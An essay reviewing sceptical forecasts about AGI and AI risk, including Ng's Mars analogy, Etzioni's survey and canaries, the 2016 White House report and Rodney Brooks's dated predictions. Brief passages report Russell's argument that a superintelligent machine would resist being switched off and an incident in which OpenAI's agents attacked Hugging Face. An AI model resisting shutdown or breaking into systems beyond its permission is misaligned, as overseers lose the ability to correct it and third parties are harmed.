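Andrew Ng made the most famous version of the objection in early 2015. It had no calculation behind it, unlike Hanson's estimate of centuries, which he had calculated from answers he collected. Ng was then chief scientist at Baidu, the Chinese search company, and had previously taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google. A reporter for the news site Fusion asked him about warnings from Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking that AI might wipe out the human race.

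That interview, now online as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, is the fullest record of what Ng said. He said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". He imagined that in hundreds of years people might have colonised Mars and be dying of pollution there, and that someone might ask how he could fail to care. He answered that "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He said AI might turn evil one day, "maybe hundreds of years from now, maybe thousands of years from now", but added "I don't know". The prospect was so distant, he said, that "I don't know how to productively work on that".

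Ng's forecast is very loose. He gave a range of hundreds to thousands of years, admitted he didn't know, and gave no probability that it might happen sooner. His argument also rested at least as much on what is productive as on how distant the prospect was, since both the Mars comparison and the remark about AI end with a claim about what is productive.

The range referred to AI turning evil, not to the arrival of AGI. When the reporter asked whether he foresaw sentient AI in 40 years, Ng replied that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas" and named no year. The reporter told readers that Ng had not answered the question. Ng evidently thought AGI was a long way off, but people who cite him as saying it was centuries away attribute to him a firmer forecast than he made.

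Ng also tied the danger to consciousness. *Ng Discovers that Mars is Suddenly Overpopulated* (2023), a post on a personal blog, quotes a second version of the remark from 2015, in which he said there was "a big difference between intelligence and sentience" and that killer robots might exist "in the far future". He told Fusion that most people he talked to did not think they were on the path to sentience. But many of the people who were worried didn't think a machine had to be sentient to be dangerous. Russell's concern, for instance, is that a very capable machine will pursue an objective that its makers specified badly, which it could do without feelings or malice. That concern would apply even if sentience were a thousand years away.

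### The remark in 2016 and 2017

Ng repeated the comparison for at least two years. Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, reported on a talk Ng gave in San Francisco in March 2016. Ng granted that robots might some day be intelligent enough to worry about, and said he did not "object to people starting committees to study this", though he did not want to sit on one.

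Ng was less tolerant in *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, a Quora answer also from his time at Baidu. He pointed out that people "haven't even landed on the planet yet" and complained that fear of killer AI was already leading policymakers to "misallocate resources to address a phantom". That complaint is hard to reconcile with having no objection to committees on the subject, unless the committees use very few resources.

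In January 2017 Ng told an audience at Stanford that there was no clear path to sentient AI and that it might take hundreds or thousands of years, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Andrew Ng* (2017). By then he was also complaining that talk of evil AI was covering up the more serious problem of people losing their jobs. Job loss had been his main worry all along. In 2015 he expected machines to displace workers faster than industrialisation had, and in 2016 he proposed that the government pay people a basic income, or pay them to study.

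### How far AI resembles a crowded Mars

Mars can't become overcrowded until people have landed there, learned to survive and stopped depending on supplies from Earth. A commenter in *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, a LessWrong discussion (UFAI means unfriendly AI), wrote that working on overpopulation on Mars would be absurd until several such events had happened. The commenter took Ng to be suggesting that worrying about AI was equally ridiculous.

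After that, crowding would develop slowly. Suppose a colony starts with 1,000 people and grows by 2% a year, close to the fastest Earth's population has ever grown. It would reach a million after about 350 years and a billion after about 700. Colonists who took a census would see the problem coming for centuries, and could deal with it quite late by having fewer children or turning ships away.

The comparison works best in that AGI in 2015 did depend on earlier events, since nobody had a method that would produce it. But thousands of well-funded researchers, including Ng's own staff, were trying to make those events happen, while nobody was trying to overpopulate Mars. Russell called the analogy false for this reason. He thought it relied on the intuition that people would never try to move billions of humans to Mars, whereas they were already putting huge resources into more capable AI.

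Some of the build-up has been slow and visible, because researchers test each new model and publish the scores. But nobody knows what score would mean trouble, so a rising score doesn't work like a census. Ng also said in his Quora answer that everyone in the field hoped for a breakthrough, which has no equivalent in population growth, and that none of them could predict when one would come. He told Fusion that computers would come to seem brilliant once "we no longer understand how they came up with a novel move". He was explaining why machines would look creative, but if people can't follow how a machine reaches its conclusions, they may also miss signs that something is wrong with it.

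The comparison is weakest in assuming, without giving a reason, that the problem can be corrected late. A surplus of colonists would not prevent a change of policy, but Russell argues that a superintelligent machine would resist being switched off, because it could not achieve its objective afterwards, and that it would have thought of the off switch before its owners reached for it. People dispute whether real systems would behave like this. If they would, the last moment would be the worst time to start trying to correct them.

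Russell argued that if astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work, because nobody could say in advance how long a solution would take. In place of Ng's Mars analogy, he proposed one in which people plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what they would breathe, drink or eat on arrival.

That corrects the main fault in Ng's version, since the danger now comes from the project people are pursuing. It is also a little unfair to him. Anyone planning a voyage to Mars knows that people need oxygen and roughly how to supply it, so they can start preparing at once. In 2015 nobody knew what sort of system AGI would be, and it was much less obvious what the equivalent of an oxygen tank was.

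The best defence of Ng is that he was explaining how he spent his own time. He was good at building speech recognition, had no particular insight into controlling machines that did not exist, and was content for others to try. The title of the LessWrong discussion originally said that Ng "disses" the concern, and another commenter objected to the word. Ng had said he didn't know how to work on the problem productively, which the commenter thought was accurate "even after looking into the issue". Ng could have added that even Russell thought there were "probably decades in which to plan". Detailed safeguards for the systems of 2015 might also have been little use for the language models that came later.

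The interview supports reading this as an account of Ng's own priorities, which a reader might find unobjectionable, but in the Quora answer he was judging how other people should spend their resources. His not knowing how to make progress was also weak evidence that nobody could. The same commenter noted that Ng had left open whether a problem might deserve work before anyone knew how to work on it productively, and that he had chosen Mars, an example where it obviously would not.

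### The test of machine translation

Ng gave Fusion one piece of evidence that human-level AI needed new ideas. Programs that translated between English and Chinese had been trained on nearly every text available in both languages, far more than a person could read in a lifetime. Yet they were much worse than human translators who had read a fraction as much. He concluded that "the human's learning algorithm is very different".

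He described the machine translation of the time accurately. Most commercial systems matched phrases statistically, and the results were often clumsy. Google began replacing its phrase-based system with a neural network in 2016. In 2017 Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and tested it first on translation. Microsoft researchers claimed in 2018 that their system matched people at translating Chinese news into English. The same year, Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk showed that professional translators still preferred the human translations when they read whole documents instead of single sentences.

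About ten years later, machine translation between English and Chinese, the pair Ng chose, was no longer far worse than human translation. By 2025, general-purpose language models led translation researchers' annual comparison of systems, and their translations of ordinary prose in major languages were often about as good as a professional's. Translation was still not solved in 2026, because the models were less dependable with literary style and with languages that have little written text.

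His observation about learning has held up better than his conclusion. Someone who hears 20,000 words a day has heard about 150 million by the age of twenty. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on roughly 300 billion words and pieces of words, over a thousand times as much. People still learn language from far less data than machines do, so they probably learn very differently. But his inference from how machines learn to how well they can perform failed, because a machine that learns inefficiently can still become a good translator if it is trained on enough text.

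There turned out to be much more training text than Ng's example allowed for. He was counting texts that existed in both languages, and the supply of those was nearly exhausted. Language models also learn from ordinary writing in each language separately, which is much more plentiful.

Ng deserves some credit. He said that new algorithms were needed, and the transformer was one. In the Quora answer he wrote that almost all the value of AI so far had come from supervised learning, in which people label the examples, and that he was excited about methods that could use unlabelled data. Language models learn mostly from unlabelled text, so he had picked a promising direction. But this makes the talk of hundreds of years look worse, because he knew that a breakthrough was possible and said that nobody could predict its date, yet still spoke as if the consequences were remote. GPT-3, which learned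 in this way, appeared about five years after the interview.

### What he kept and what he dropped

In December 2023 Ng gave evidence to a US Senate forum on AI. The *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* repeats part of his earlier position almost word for word. He saw no "plausible path" from AI to human extinction, much as he had seen no "realistic path" from current software to evil machines in 2015. But the statement replaces his references to Mars and hundreds of years with a calculation about the next 100 years.

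Ng imagined a catastrophe in three steps. One of the world's top AI systems would have to adopt a goal that involved wiping out humanity, which he gave a chance of less than 1 in 1,000. The other leading systems would have to fail to expose or stop it (less than 1 in 100), and it would have to gain the means to kill everyone, such as nuclear weapons (less than 1 in 100). Multiplying these upper limits gives 1 in 10 million. *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (Constantin, 2026) reported this figure as Ng's estimate. Ng had presented it as a hypothetical example of how to make such an estimate and called its assumptions debatable, though he did believe the risk was "vanishingly small".

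The estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. If companies release five top systems a year, there will be 500 over the century, and each can have only about a 1 in 500,000 chance of taking the first step if the total is to stay below 1 in 1,000. Multiplying the figures also works only if each one assumes the earlier steps have already happened. Systems built by similar methods may share the same fault, which would make them less able to stop one another, and a system that has already evaded the others is presumably more likely than average to succeed at the last step. Someone who puts each step at 1 in 10 gets 1 in 1,000, ten thousand times higher than the original estimate.

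Ng defended his first figure partly by arguing that advanced systems already knew people wanted them to obey the law. In 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and code. A break-in is far less serious than a plan to kill everyone, but it shows that knowing what people want is not enough to make a system comply.

In 2015 Ng did not know how anyone could work on the problem, but in his Senate statement he recommended a way. He asked Congress to fund the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Department of Energy and other agencies to set out how various catastrophes could happen and estimate the odds of each, though he expected the work to show that many of the fears were unrealistic.

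Ng has remained doubtful about AGI itself, and he has become more specific. The Hans India's *Andrew Ng* quotes him telling an audience at the start-up investor Y Combinator in 2025 that AGI "has been overhyped" and that people would be able to do many things that AI could not "for a long time". He called it a distant possibility at a New York conference later that year, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Andrew Ng Joins Ongoing Row on AGI, Calls it 'Limited'*. PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Andrew Ng Expects Decades-Long Wait For AGI* reports that in February 2026 he put it decades away and defined it as AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, including learning to drive. This estimate can't be compared directly with his earlier "hundreds of years", which was for evil or sentient machines.

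A month earlier, in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, Ng (2026) had complained that businesses justify claims of imminent AGI by setting a low bar, and proposed what he called the Turing-AGI Test. A judge designs several days of work for a candidate, either an AI system or a skilled professional, who has a computer with internet access and software such as a browser and Zoom. The candidate might train as a call-centre operator and then take calls, with feedback along the way. The AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person. Nobody tells the candidate the task in advance, so developers can't tune a system to it as they can with a published set of questions.

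Because of the training period, this tests whether an AI can learn a new job from a little experience, the ability Ng found missing in 2015. It is also easier to meet than his definition, because an AI could master every kind of remote office work and still be unable to learn to drive. So his forecast of decades might be right for one and wrong for the other.

Others in the industry think much less work remains. Raj (2026), in *Superintelligence is arriving*, reported in November 2026 that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, thought the remaining gaps were "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation" and no longer intelligence. A judge in Ng's test would look for this kind of know-how, so the two men may disagree more about how long the remaining work will take than about what current systems can do.

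Ng's language about the danger of AI has hardly softened. In September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning, he called fears of extinction "much more science fiction than science" (NDTV, *Much More Science Fiction Than Science*). He also still accuses large companies, as he did before the Senate, of encouraging the fear so that regulation will keep out competitors. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) answered commentators who make this accusation by saying that the heads of the AI companies were giving the same warnings before they had companies. A company can also profit from a warning that is true, and Ng himself told the Senate that some of the people who promote such fears are sincere.

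Ng has largely given up his old worry about jobs and now considers much of the talk about job displacement to be hype. In 2017 he said that hype about evil AI was distracting people from job displacement. In NDTV's *Keep Learning New Skills, Jobs Will be There*, a report on a summit in New Delhi in October 2026, he said AI was "just not good enough to destroy the vast majority of jobs" and accused businesses of exaggerating the losses.

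At the same summit, he called the Hugging Face attack a set of "engineering problems to be solved", according to NDTV Profit's *A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make* (2026). He credited OpenAI with taking the security of its agents more seriously and said there was important work to do "to corral the AI systems". He compared this to aviation, where engineers made aircraft safe by repeatedly finding and fixing faults, and said "we are now in the middle of that process with AI".

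This argument is better than the one about Mars, but the two are incompatible, because nobody can be in the middle of fixing a problem that is too remote to work on. This argument also depends on people being able to correct mistakes after they happen. Aviation became safe because even the worst crashes left investigators alive to find the cause. The same method suits AI as long as its failures are like the attack on Hugging Face, which people noticed and survived. Ng expects them to stay that way, mainly because he still sees no path to anything worse.

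## Two appeals to expert opinion in 2016: Etzioni's survey and the White House report

Unlike Ng, who was speaking for himself, Oren Etzioni set out to show that AI experts as a group did not expect superintelligence soon. In September 2016 he argued in MIT Technology Review against Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* had done much to spread the worry. Bostrom had cited surveys of AI researchers on when human-level AI might arrive. Etzioni criticized these surveys and ran his own.

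According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019), the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society in the field, sent an anonymous survey to 193 of its Fellows in March 2016. AAAI gives the title of Fellow to people with a long record of important work. The survey's only question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we" would achieve it. Eighty Fellows answered, a response rate of 41%.

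| Answer | Years covered | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 2016 to 2026 | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 2026 to 2041 | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | After 2041 | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | None | 25% | 20 |

The poll is good evidence that experts in 2016 did not expect superintelligence within a decade. None of the 80 respondents did, and they were right, since the decade ended in March 2026 without a machine that outperformed the best people in practically every field. Six Fellows chose 10 to 25 years, a period that ends in 2041.

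A quarter of the Fellows who replied said that superintelligence would never arrive, but some of them may still have expected machines to match people. The other 113 Fellows did not reply, so their views are unknown.

### What "more than 25 years" covers

The most popular answer had no upper limit, so a Fellow who expected superintelligence in 2042 and one who expected it in 2500 had to choose the same answer. The poll therefore can't show that experts thought it was centuries away. Carmichael (2016) wrote in *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition* that many of the Fellows would have said "several centuries from now" if they'd had that option. Etzioni did quote one Fellow who thought centuries most likely, but nobody asked the other Fellows whether they thought so too.

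The answers also don't show how likely each Fellow thought an early arrival was. A Fellow who gave superintelligence a steady 2.5% chance of arriving each year would have a median arrival date of 2043 and should choose "more than 25 years", despite seeing a 22% chance of arrival by 2026 and a 47% chance by 2041. A Fellow with a steady yearly chance and a median of 2500 should choose the same answer, but would see less than a 4% chance of arrival by 2041.

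Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell replied to Etzioni in MIT Technology Review. Russell had answered the survey and had chosen "more than 25 years". Etzioni had called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that people who gave such answers did not see a threat. He had therefore counted Russell, one of the best-known experts worried about AI, as unworried. Bostrom would have been counted the same way, because he had written that the researchers in his own surveys gave too little weight to late dates.

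Etzioni had not asked the Fellows whether AI was a threat, though his article's subtitle said that few experts believed it was. Bostrom had asked the most cited AI researchers about this. According to Dafoe and Russell, more than half of those who answered saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad on balance or catastrophic for humanity.

The two surveys produced similar dates. More than half of Bostrom's respondents thought even a 50% chance of human-level AI was over 25 years away, so most of them would presumably have put superintelligence later still. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which Bostrom ran at Oxford, noted that a more detailed comparison by Dafoe and Russell also found the results similar. Dafoe and Russell also pointed out that 75% of Etzioni's respondents expected superintelligence eventually, a figure that would have supported a very different headline.

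Dafoe and Russell asked whether people should ignore a catastrophe because most experts think it is more than 25 years away, and said that by this logic people should also ignore climate change. The objection is fair, but it doesn't show that the two dangers are equally well established. Climate scientists in 2016 had decades of measurements, while the case that superintelligence was dangerous was still mostly theoretical.

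In a response dated 2 November, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He defended the poll as unique data on a question that people ought to settle with data, but did not address the point about Russell's answer. His own opinion was milder than the article's headline. He had told Carmichael that malevolent AI was "a reasonable thing to think about" on a scale of 50 or 100 years and more, close to the 70 or 80 years Russell had in mind. The two men disagreed much less about the date than about whether anyone needed to act soon.

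### Etzioni's canaries

In a February 2020 article, Etzioni listed developments that would warn people that human-level AI was getting close, instead of asking experts for a date again. He called these developments canaries, after the birds miners took underground to detect gas. *Response to Oren Etzioni*, a post on the LessWrong forum, reprints the article with objections throughout.

One canary was a program that could formulate its own learning problems. Etzioni considered "machine learning" a misnomer, because people choose the problem, label the data and decide what counts as success, and the machine only does the statistics at the end. He compared using the term to saying that baby penguins know how to fish when their parents catch the fish and feed it to them. The other canaries were a car that drives as well as a person, an AI doctor that can handle a human doctor's wide range of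 tasks, and a program that can hold a substantive conversation on a rich topic.

To show how far off the last of these was, he told Amazon's voice assistant Alexa that his trophy did not fit into his carry-on because it was too large, and asked what he should do. Alexa could not tell him. The answer depends on recognizing that "it" means the trophy, not the bag. Etzioni thought a machine that passed a full Turing test, in which a judge can't tell it from a person in conversation, would show that human-level AI had already arrived, so he did not count the test as a canary.

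Etzioni wrote that Ng's comparison with Mars was entirely correct until the canaries started dying. In Stanford HAI's *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?*, an October 2020 interview, he said that none had died yet. He thought the danger remained hypothetical and "decades, maybe even centuries out" as long as none did.

Conversation was the first of Etzioni's canaries, or warning signs, to be triggered. Chatbots based on language models have held long, substantive conversations since about 2023. The trophy puzzle was already a poor test when Etzioni chose it. Researchers at his own institute had reported in 2019 that a program solved 90% of a standard set of such puzzles, close to the human score, although they suspected that it was exploiting quirks in the wording. Etzioni had also told Stanford HAI that he would begin a serious Turing test with the SAT, the American college entrance exam, including the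 essays. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 scored 1410 out of 1600 on the SAT's reading, writing and mathematics sections. The SAT was only the start of the test Etzioni had in mind, but he had said that nobody should rely on GPT-3 for it.

The other three are harder to judge. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in a number of cities, but only within areas their operators have chosen. In a Google study published in 2025, specialist doctors rated an AI system above primary-care doctors on most measures after text consultations with actors playing patients. Such consultations are one part of a doctor's job, and no AI system yet does the whole job. The third milestone is formulating learning problems. Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, built a system that came up with a machine-learning hypothesis, wrote the code, ran the experiments and wrote a paper, which reviewers for a conference workshop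 accepted in 2025. People still chose the general topic. On Etzioni's narrower description, in which a program defines the task and the measure of success, this milestone has at least nearly been reached. It has not been reached if the program must also want to learn something for reasons of its own, as his example of a teenager learning to drive suggests.

Etzioni now stresses reliability. In an early 2026 talk, reported in GeekWire's *Agents, OpenAI, deepfakes and the messy reality of the AI boom*, he said that an AI agent might save an hour and a half of work on one request and produce garbage on a nearly identical one. He called agents "power tools, but still tools" and said that "artificial reliability" was "still a ways off". This unreliability is a good reason to doubt that AI has fully met the driving and medical canaries, since both jobs depend on coping with unusual cases. It matters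 less for the conversation canary, for which he had set no reliability standard.

Etzioni had promised that once a canary collapsed, people would have "ample time" to design off-switches and decide what AI must never do. *Response to Oren Etzioni* objected that this contradicts the rest of his argument. If a canary's collapse means that human-level AI is near, there may not be ample time, and if decades still remain, the collapse is not much of a warning. It also said that off-switches would be much harder to design than Etzioni assumed. A commenter added that early safety work could help people choose which kind of AI to build, and that this advice would be useless if it came only when AGI was close.

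Englander (2020), in *New article from Oren Etzioni*, offered a partial defence, arguing that engineers would have to solve limited versions of the safety problem before fully self-driving cars and AI doctors could enter everyday use. Englander left open whether those solutions would still work for AGI. This defence did not extend to the conversation canary, because companies could release a chatbot that talked well without making it safe enough to perform surgery.

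Etzioni also compared planning for very unlikely catastrophes to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should act as if God exists because being wrong would mean an infinite loss. The LessWrong post argued that the chance of human-level AI arriving soon might be small, but was much higher than the chance of a house fire, which people insure against. Etzioni's own forecasts don't suggest that the chance was tiny. In 2016 he had told Carmichael that driving would be a hobby within 25 years, so he expected one of his later canaries to die by about 2041, within the period he had treated as foreseeable.

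He chose the four canaries by his own judgement. Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone later proposed a more systematic method in *Artificial Canaries*. Experts map which abilities depend on which others, then watch for the ones that many others depend on. This would at least explain why one canary should matter more than another, though the timing would still be uncertain.

### The White House report

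In his response to Dafoe and Russell, Etzioni said that a new White House report had eased some of his concern about media coverage of Bostrom. The National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the US government, published the report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, on 12 October 2016. Officials had co-hosted five public workshops and collected 161 written submissions.

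The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of superintelligence, reprints parts of several submissions in *White House submissions and report on AI safety*. AAAI told the government that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence as Bostrom described it. A group within the ACM, a society of computer scientists, thought superintelligence was decades away and perhaps impossible. But AAAI also called for public funding of a new discipline of AI safety engineering. Bostrom's institute listed four research topics it considered ready to fund, including how to keep a machine from resisting interruption.

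The council said that general AI, roughly what AGI means here, would not arrive "for at least decades", and described this as the consensus of private-sector experts. In the cover letter, John Holdren, President Obama's science adviser, and Megan Smith, the chief technology officer, called it "very unlikely" within 20 years. That forecast runs until October 2036, so it is still open.

People who cite the report as official support for a distant date tend to leave out its footnotes. One gives the range of expert opinion on AGI as 2030 to centuries away, and 2030 was then 14 years off. Another cites a review that found technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than a coin flip. The main text also cites a survey in which half the researchers put the chance of human-level AI by 2040 at 50% or more. Someone who put it at exactly 50%, and the chance by late 2036 at only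 5%, would have to assign 45% to the roughly four years in between. The council called the survey's predictions highly uncertain, but did not explain why its own prediction was more certain.

The White House report predicted a long wait mainly because each narrow application seemed to need its own methods. It described a "broad chasm" between such systems and general AI, and said that nobody had found a feasible way to generalise one narrow solution into broadly intelligent behaviour. This was a fair description of AI in 2016, but four years later GPT-3 could do many different tasks after a single training run.

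The council had asked researchers at the workshops how the government would recognise that general AI might be approaching. Some said systems would handle broader and less structured tasks, and the council gave the example of a robot as good as a person at all routine housecleaning. Others would look for one method that replaced several separate ones, or for progress on transfer learning, in which a program applies what it learned in one task to another. The council's example was a program that learned to translate English into Spanish and could then quickly learn to translate Chinese into French or write poetry in Russian. Language models have clearly produced the last two signs, but the housecleaning robot does not exist yet. The researchers offered these signs as reasons to think general AI might be closer, not as proof that it had arrived.

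In its best-known sentence on policy, the report says that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". The reason, which people quote much less often, is that the council thought the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. The council argued that the best way to prepare for extreme risks was to deal with existing security, privacy and safety problems while funding research on more advanced AI and how to manage it.

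It also recommended that a government subcommittee monitor milestones and report on them to senior officials, that the government watch progress in other countries, and that companies keep the government informed. MIRI called the result "very promising", which suggests that the White House had not dismissed the subject. Obama similarly told *Wired* that there was some prudence in watching for benchmarks, so that over three or five decades later generations could "see it coming and figure it out".

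### Whether policy would be the same either way

The council's argument is sound for policies, such as better computer security, that are worth adopting whether or not superintelligence is a danger. But it can't be used to decide how much to spend. An official who sees a 10% chance of catastrophe and one who sees a 0.1% chance might both fund research on controlling advanced AI, but one might want a budget a hundred times larger than the other.

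At least one critic wanted a different policy immediately. Hibbard (2016), in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, argued that the council recommended weak rules on openness because it underestimated what AI would become. (OSTP is the White House science office.) He wanted the public to have a right to know the purpose and workings of every advanced AI system, and he wanted the government to search for powerful systems as it does for nuclear weapons. Few people would accept such a search if they expected AI to remain a collection of narrow tools.

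Governments began to act on the more extreme fears in 2023. In October, President Biden ordered companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and to share the results of safety tests. The order's definition of the models it covered mentioned evading human control through deception. In November, 28 countries and the European Union warned of possible catastrophic harm in a declaration signed at Bletchley Park in England, and Britain set up an institute to test advanced models. The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates everyday uses such as hiring software and puts extra duties on the makers of the most heavily trained general models.

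Much of this fits what the council had said. A model that helps someone build a biological weapon is dangerous whether or not superintelligence ever arrives, so testing for that ability makes sense either way. Even Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, which calls the fear of a machine takeover badly mistaken, says that developing independent expertise to monitor, test and approve the more powerful systems should be a priority.

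Yet long-term concerns had begun to influence policy within seven years, long before the council expected general AI. One could reasonably defend the report by saying that its claim covered only the near to medium term, and that the government was supposed to use monitoring to decide when to change course. But that defence makes the claim about identical policies temporary, so officials would have to keep checking it.

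Later events show that policy depends on more than forecasts. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. In September 2026 he ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. For now the new term covers the same technologies as the old one, so the order does not mean that superintelligence in Bostrom's sense has arrived. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reported that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition.

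On the same day, Trump and the heads of several technology companies signed a voluntary accord. According to RedState's *Trump Officially Inaugurates New Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), the companies' commitments include monitoring their models' capabilities and alignment (whether the models do what their makers intend) and bringing in an outside auditor. People worried about ordinary hacking and those worried about losing control of AI could both support these measures.

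They would be much less likely to agree about a ban. In Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, calls for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Persuasion's sceptic rejects a ban because it might prevent people from using AI to develop vaccines or deflect an asteroid. Losing some of these benefits may be justified if superintelligence is a serious threat, but otherwise a ban has large drawbacks and protects people from very little.

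The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who expects AI to spread gradually like earlier technologies, has noticed the same change in people's personal decisions. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the text of a conference talk, he said the difference between the two views used to be academic, but their practical consequences are now "very, very different". Someone who expects AI to replace all human work within a few years might try to get rich quickly, while he would advise people to build skills. He and Sayash Kapoor had applied similar reasoning to policy in an earlier essay, arguing that restricting powerful AI to a few companies would concentrate power and make society more fragile, so this precaution against superintelligence could do harm if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology.

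Even monitoring, which both sides could support, became harder. The council had warned that competition might make companies more secretive. In 2023 OpenAI published GPT-4's test scores but withheld its size, design and details of its training data, citing competition as well as safety. Biden's order required companies to disclose some information to the government, but it lasted only 15 months, and the 2026 accord is again voluntary. Whether people see AGI coming, as Obama hoped, therefore depends partly on what the companies building it choose to reveal.

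## Rodney Brooks's dated predictions

The roboticist Rodney Brooks puts dates on his forecasts and grades them every January, so his scepticism is easier to check than Ng's or Etzioni's. He directed MIT's AI laboratory for ten years and co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. In November 2014, before he began dating his forecasts, he wrote an essay telling people who feared malevolent AI to relax. It appeared on Robohub as *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014).

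Brooks called it a mistake to worry about such an AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". It would have to understand the world directly, handle objects better than people do, with hands or other tools, and understand people well enough to outwit them. He expected this to take thousands of researchers "most likely, centuries". He thought AI might, with spectacular luck, have the intentions of a lizard within thirty years. He pointed out that people had built winged aircraft for over a century but had only recently got one to land on a branch. He said this required working out the mathematics of stalling, not just faster computers.

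Yet he also called the time scale "a completely open question". He cited a report by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala on 95 predictions of human-level AI, which found that experts did no better than anyone else and tended to name a date 15 to 25 years ahead. He concluded that "no one knows, they just guess". If so, his own guess of centuries deserves no more trust than the experts' guesses. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Rodney Brooks talks about Evil AI and mentions MIRI* found him "a little glib" and would not rule out a surprise breakthrough within 25 years, but agreed that safety research was "probably mostly premature".

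In *Architects of Intelligence*, Ford (2018) asked leading AI researchers when there would be at least a 50% chance that AGI existed. Brooks said 2200. In the extract on the website of Packt, Ford's publisher, 18 people answer and five decline. Brooks's date was the latest and Kurzweil's, 2029, was the earliest. They were the only two who agreed to go on the record.

Brooks confirmed his answer of 2200 in May 2019 but added that he wished he had said 2300, the year he was by then using in his talks (*AGI Has Been Delayed*). The 18 guesses averaged 2099, or 2093 without his. He moved his median by a century in about six months without giving a new calculation, so neither 2200 nor 2300 should be taken as precise. He also did not say how likely he thought an early arrival was.

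### The list of 1 January 2018

Brooks (2018), in *My Dated Predictions*, made forecasts about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel up to 1 January 2050, just after his 95th birthday. He labelled predictions NET ("no earlier than") if something would not happen before the stated year, BY if it would happen by then, and NIML ("not in my lifetime") if it would not happen before 2050. Some entries have both a NET and a BY date, giving a window.

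Brooks based his dates on how much of a technology already existed. He expected a very long wait for anything not yet demonstrated in a laboratory, and a long one for anything that existed only as a prototype. He was more hopeful about things that were already produced in quantity and only needed improvement. By this standard, electric cars were easy, because carmakers already knew how to make brakes, seats and windows, whereas almost everything in the hyperloop, a proposed system of passenger capsules in tubes, still had to be invented.

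| Forecast | Date given in 2018 | Brooks's verdict by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Correct |
| A conversational agent that keeps long-term context and does not easily fall into repeated patterns | Demonstration not before 2023, in use 2025 | Too optimistic |
| A robot that carries a parcel from a van to inside the front door | Demonstration not before 2025, in use not before 2028 | Correct, the second date called early |
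| A robot that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | Not before 2028 | Correct, called early |
| A robot that can get around almost any American home | Demonstration not before 2026, products not before 2030 | No demonstration yet |
| Dexterous robot hands, generally available | 2030 to 2040 | Open |
| An AI system with an ongoing existence, at the level of a mouse | Not before 2030 | Open |
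| A robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | Not before 2048 | Open |
| A robot with any real idea of its own existence, or of people as a six-year-old understands them | Not before 2050 | Open |

The other AI predictions were about what investors, researchers and the press would think. One was that by 2020 the popular press would be running stories that the era of deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) was over. Brooks (2022), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*, considered this fulfilled because outlets such as The Economist had accepted that deep learning was oversold. The press may well have run such stories, although the era of deep learning was not over.

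Below the table, Brooks made a broader forecast without a date. He said there would be no general intelligence that could suddenly do all sorts of things people can do, only "point solutions for a long, long time to come", meaning systems that each do one job. He said the field was less than 1% of the way to human-level AI, but admitted that he had made up the percentage.

### The marks he gave himself

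In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judged that his forecasts had held up pretty well but that he had been "a little too optimistic" overall. Asked whether he had seen language models coming, he answered "No and yes". He had said that something big would arrive no earlier than 2023 and that someone would already have published the key idea. ChatGPT took over public discussion of AI in 2023, and the paper that introduced the transformer dates from 2017. But he conceded that he'd had no idea it would be language models and was lucky with the year.

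The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) also credited him with this forecast. The forecast looks weaker beside what he wrote in January 2022, when he listed transformers among the candidates but said there was "nothing as astounding or important as people imagine" in the language models that used them. He complained that every candidate derived from deep learning, and wrote that if the field produced nothing else, he would be terribly disappointed and would probably have to give himself a bad grade. Language models are deep neural networks, so by that standard he should have marked the forecast down.

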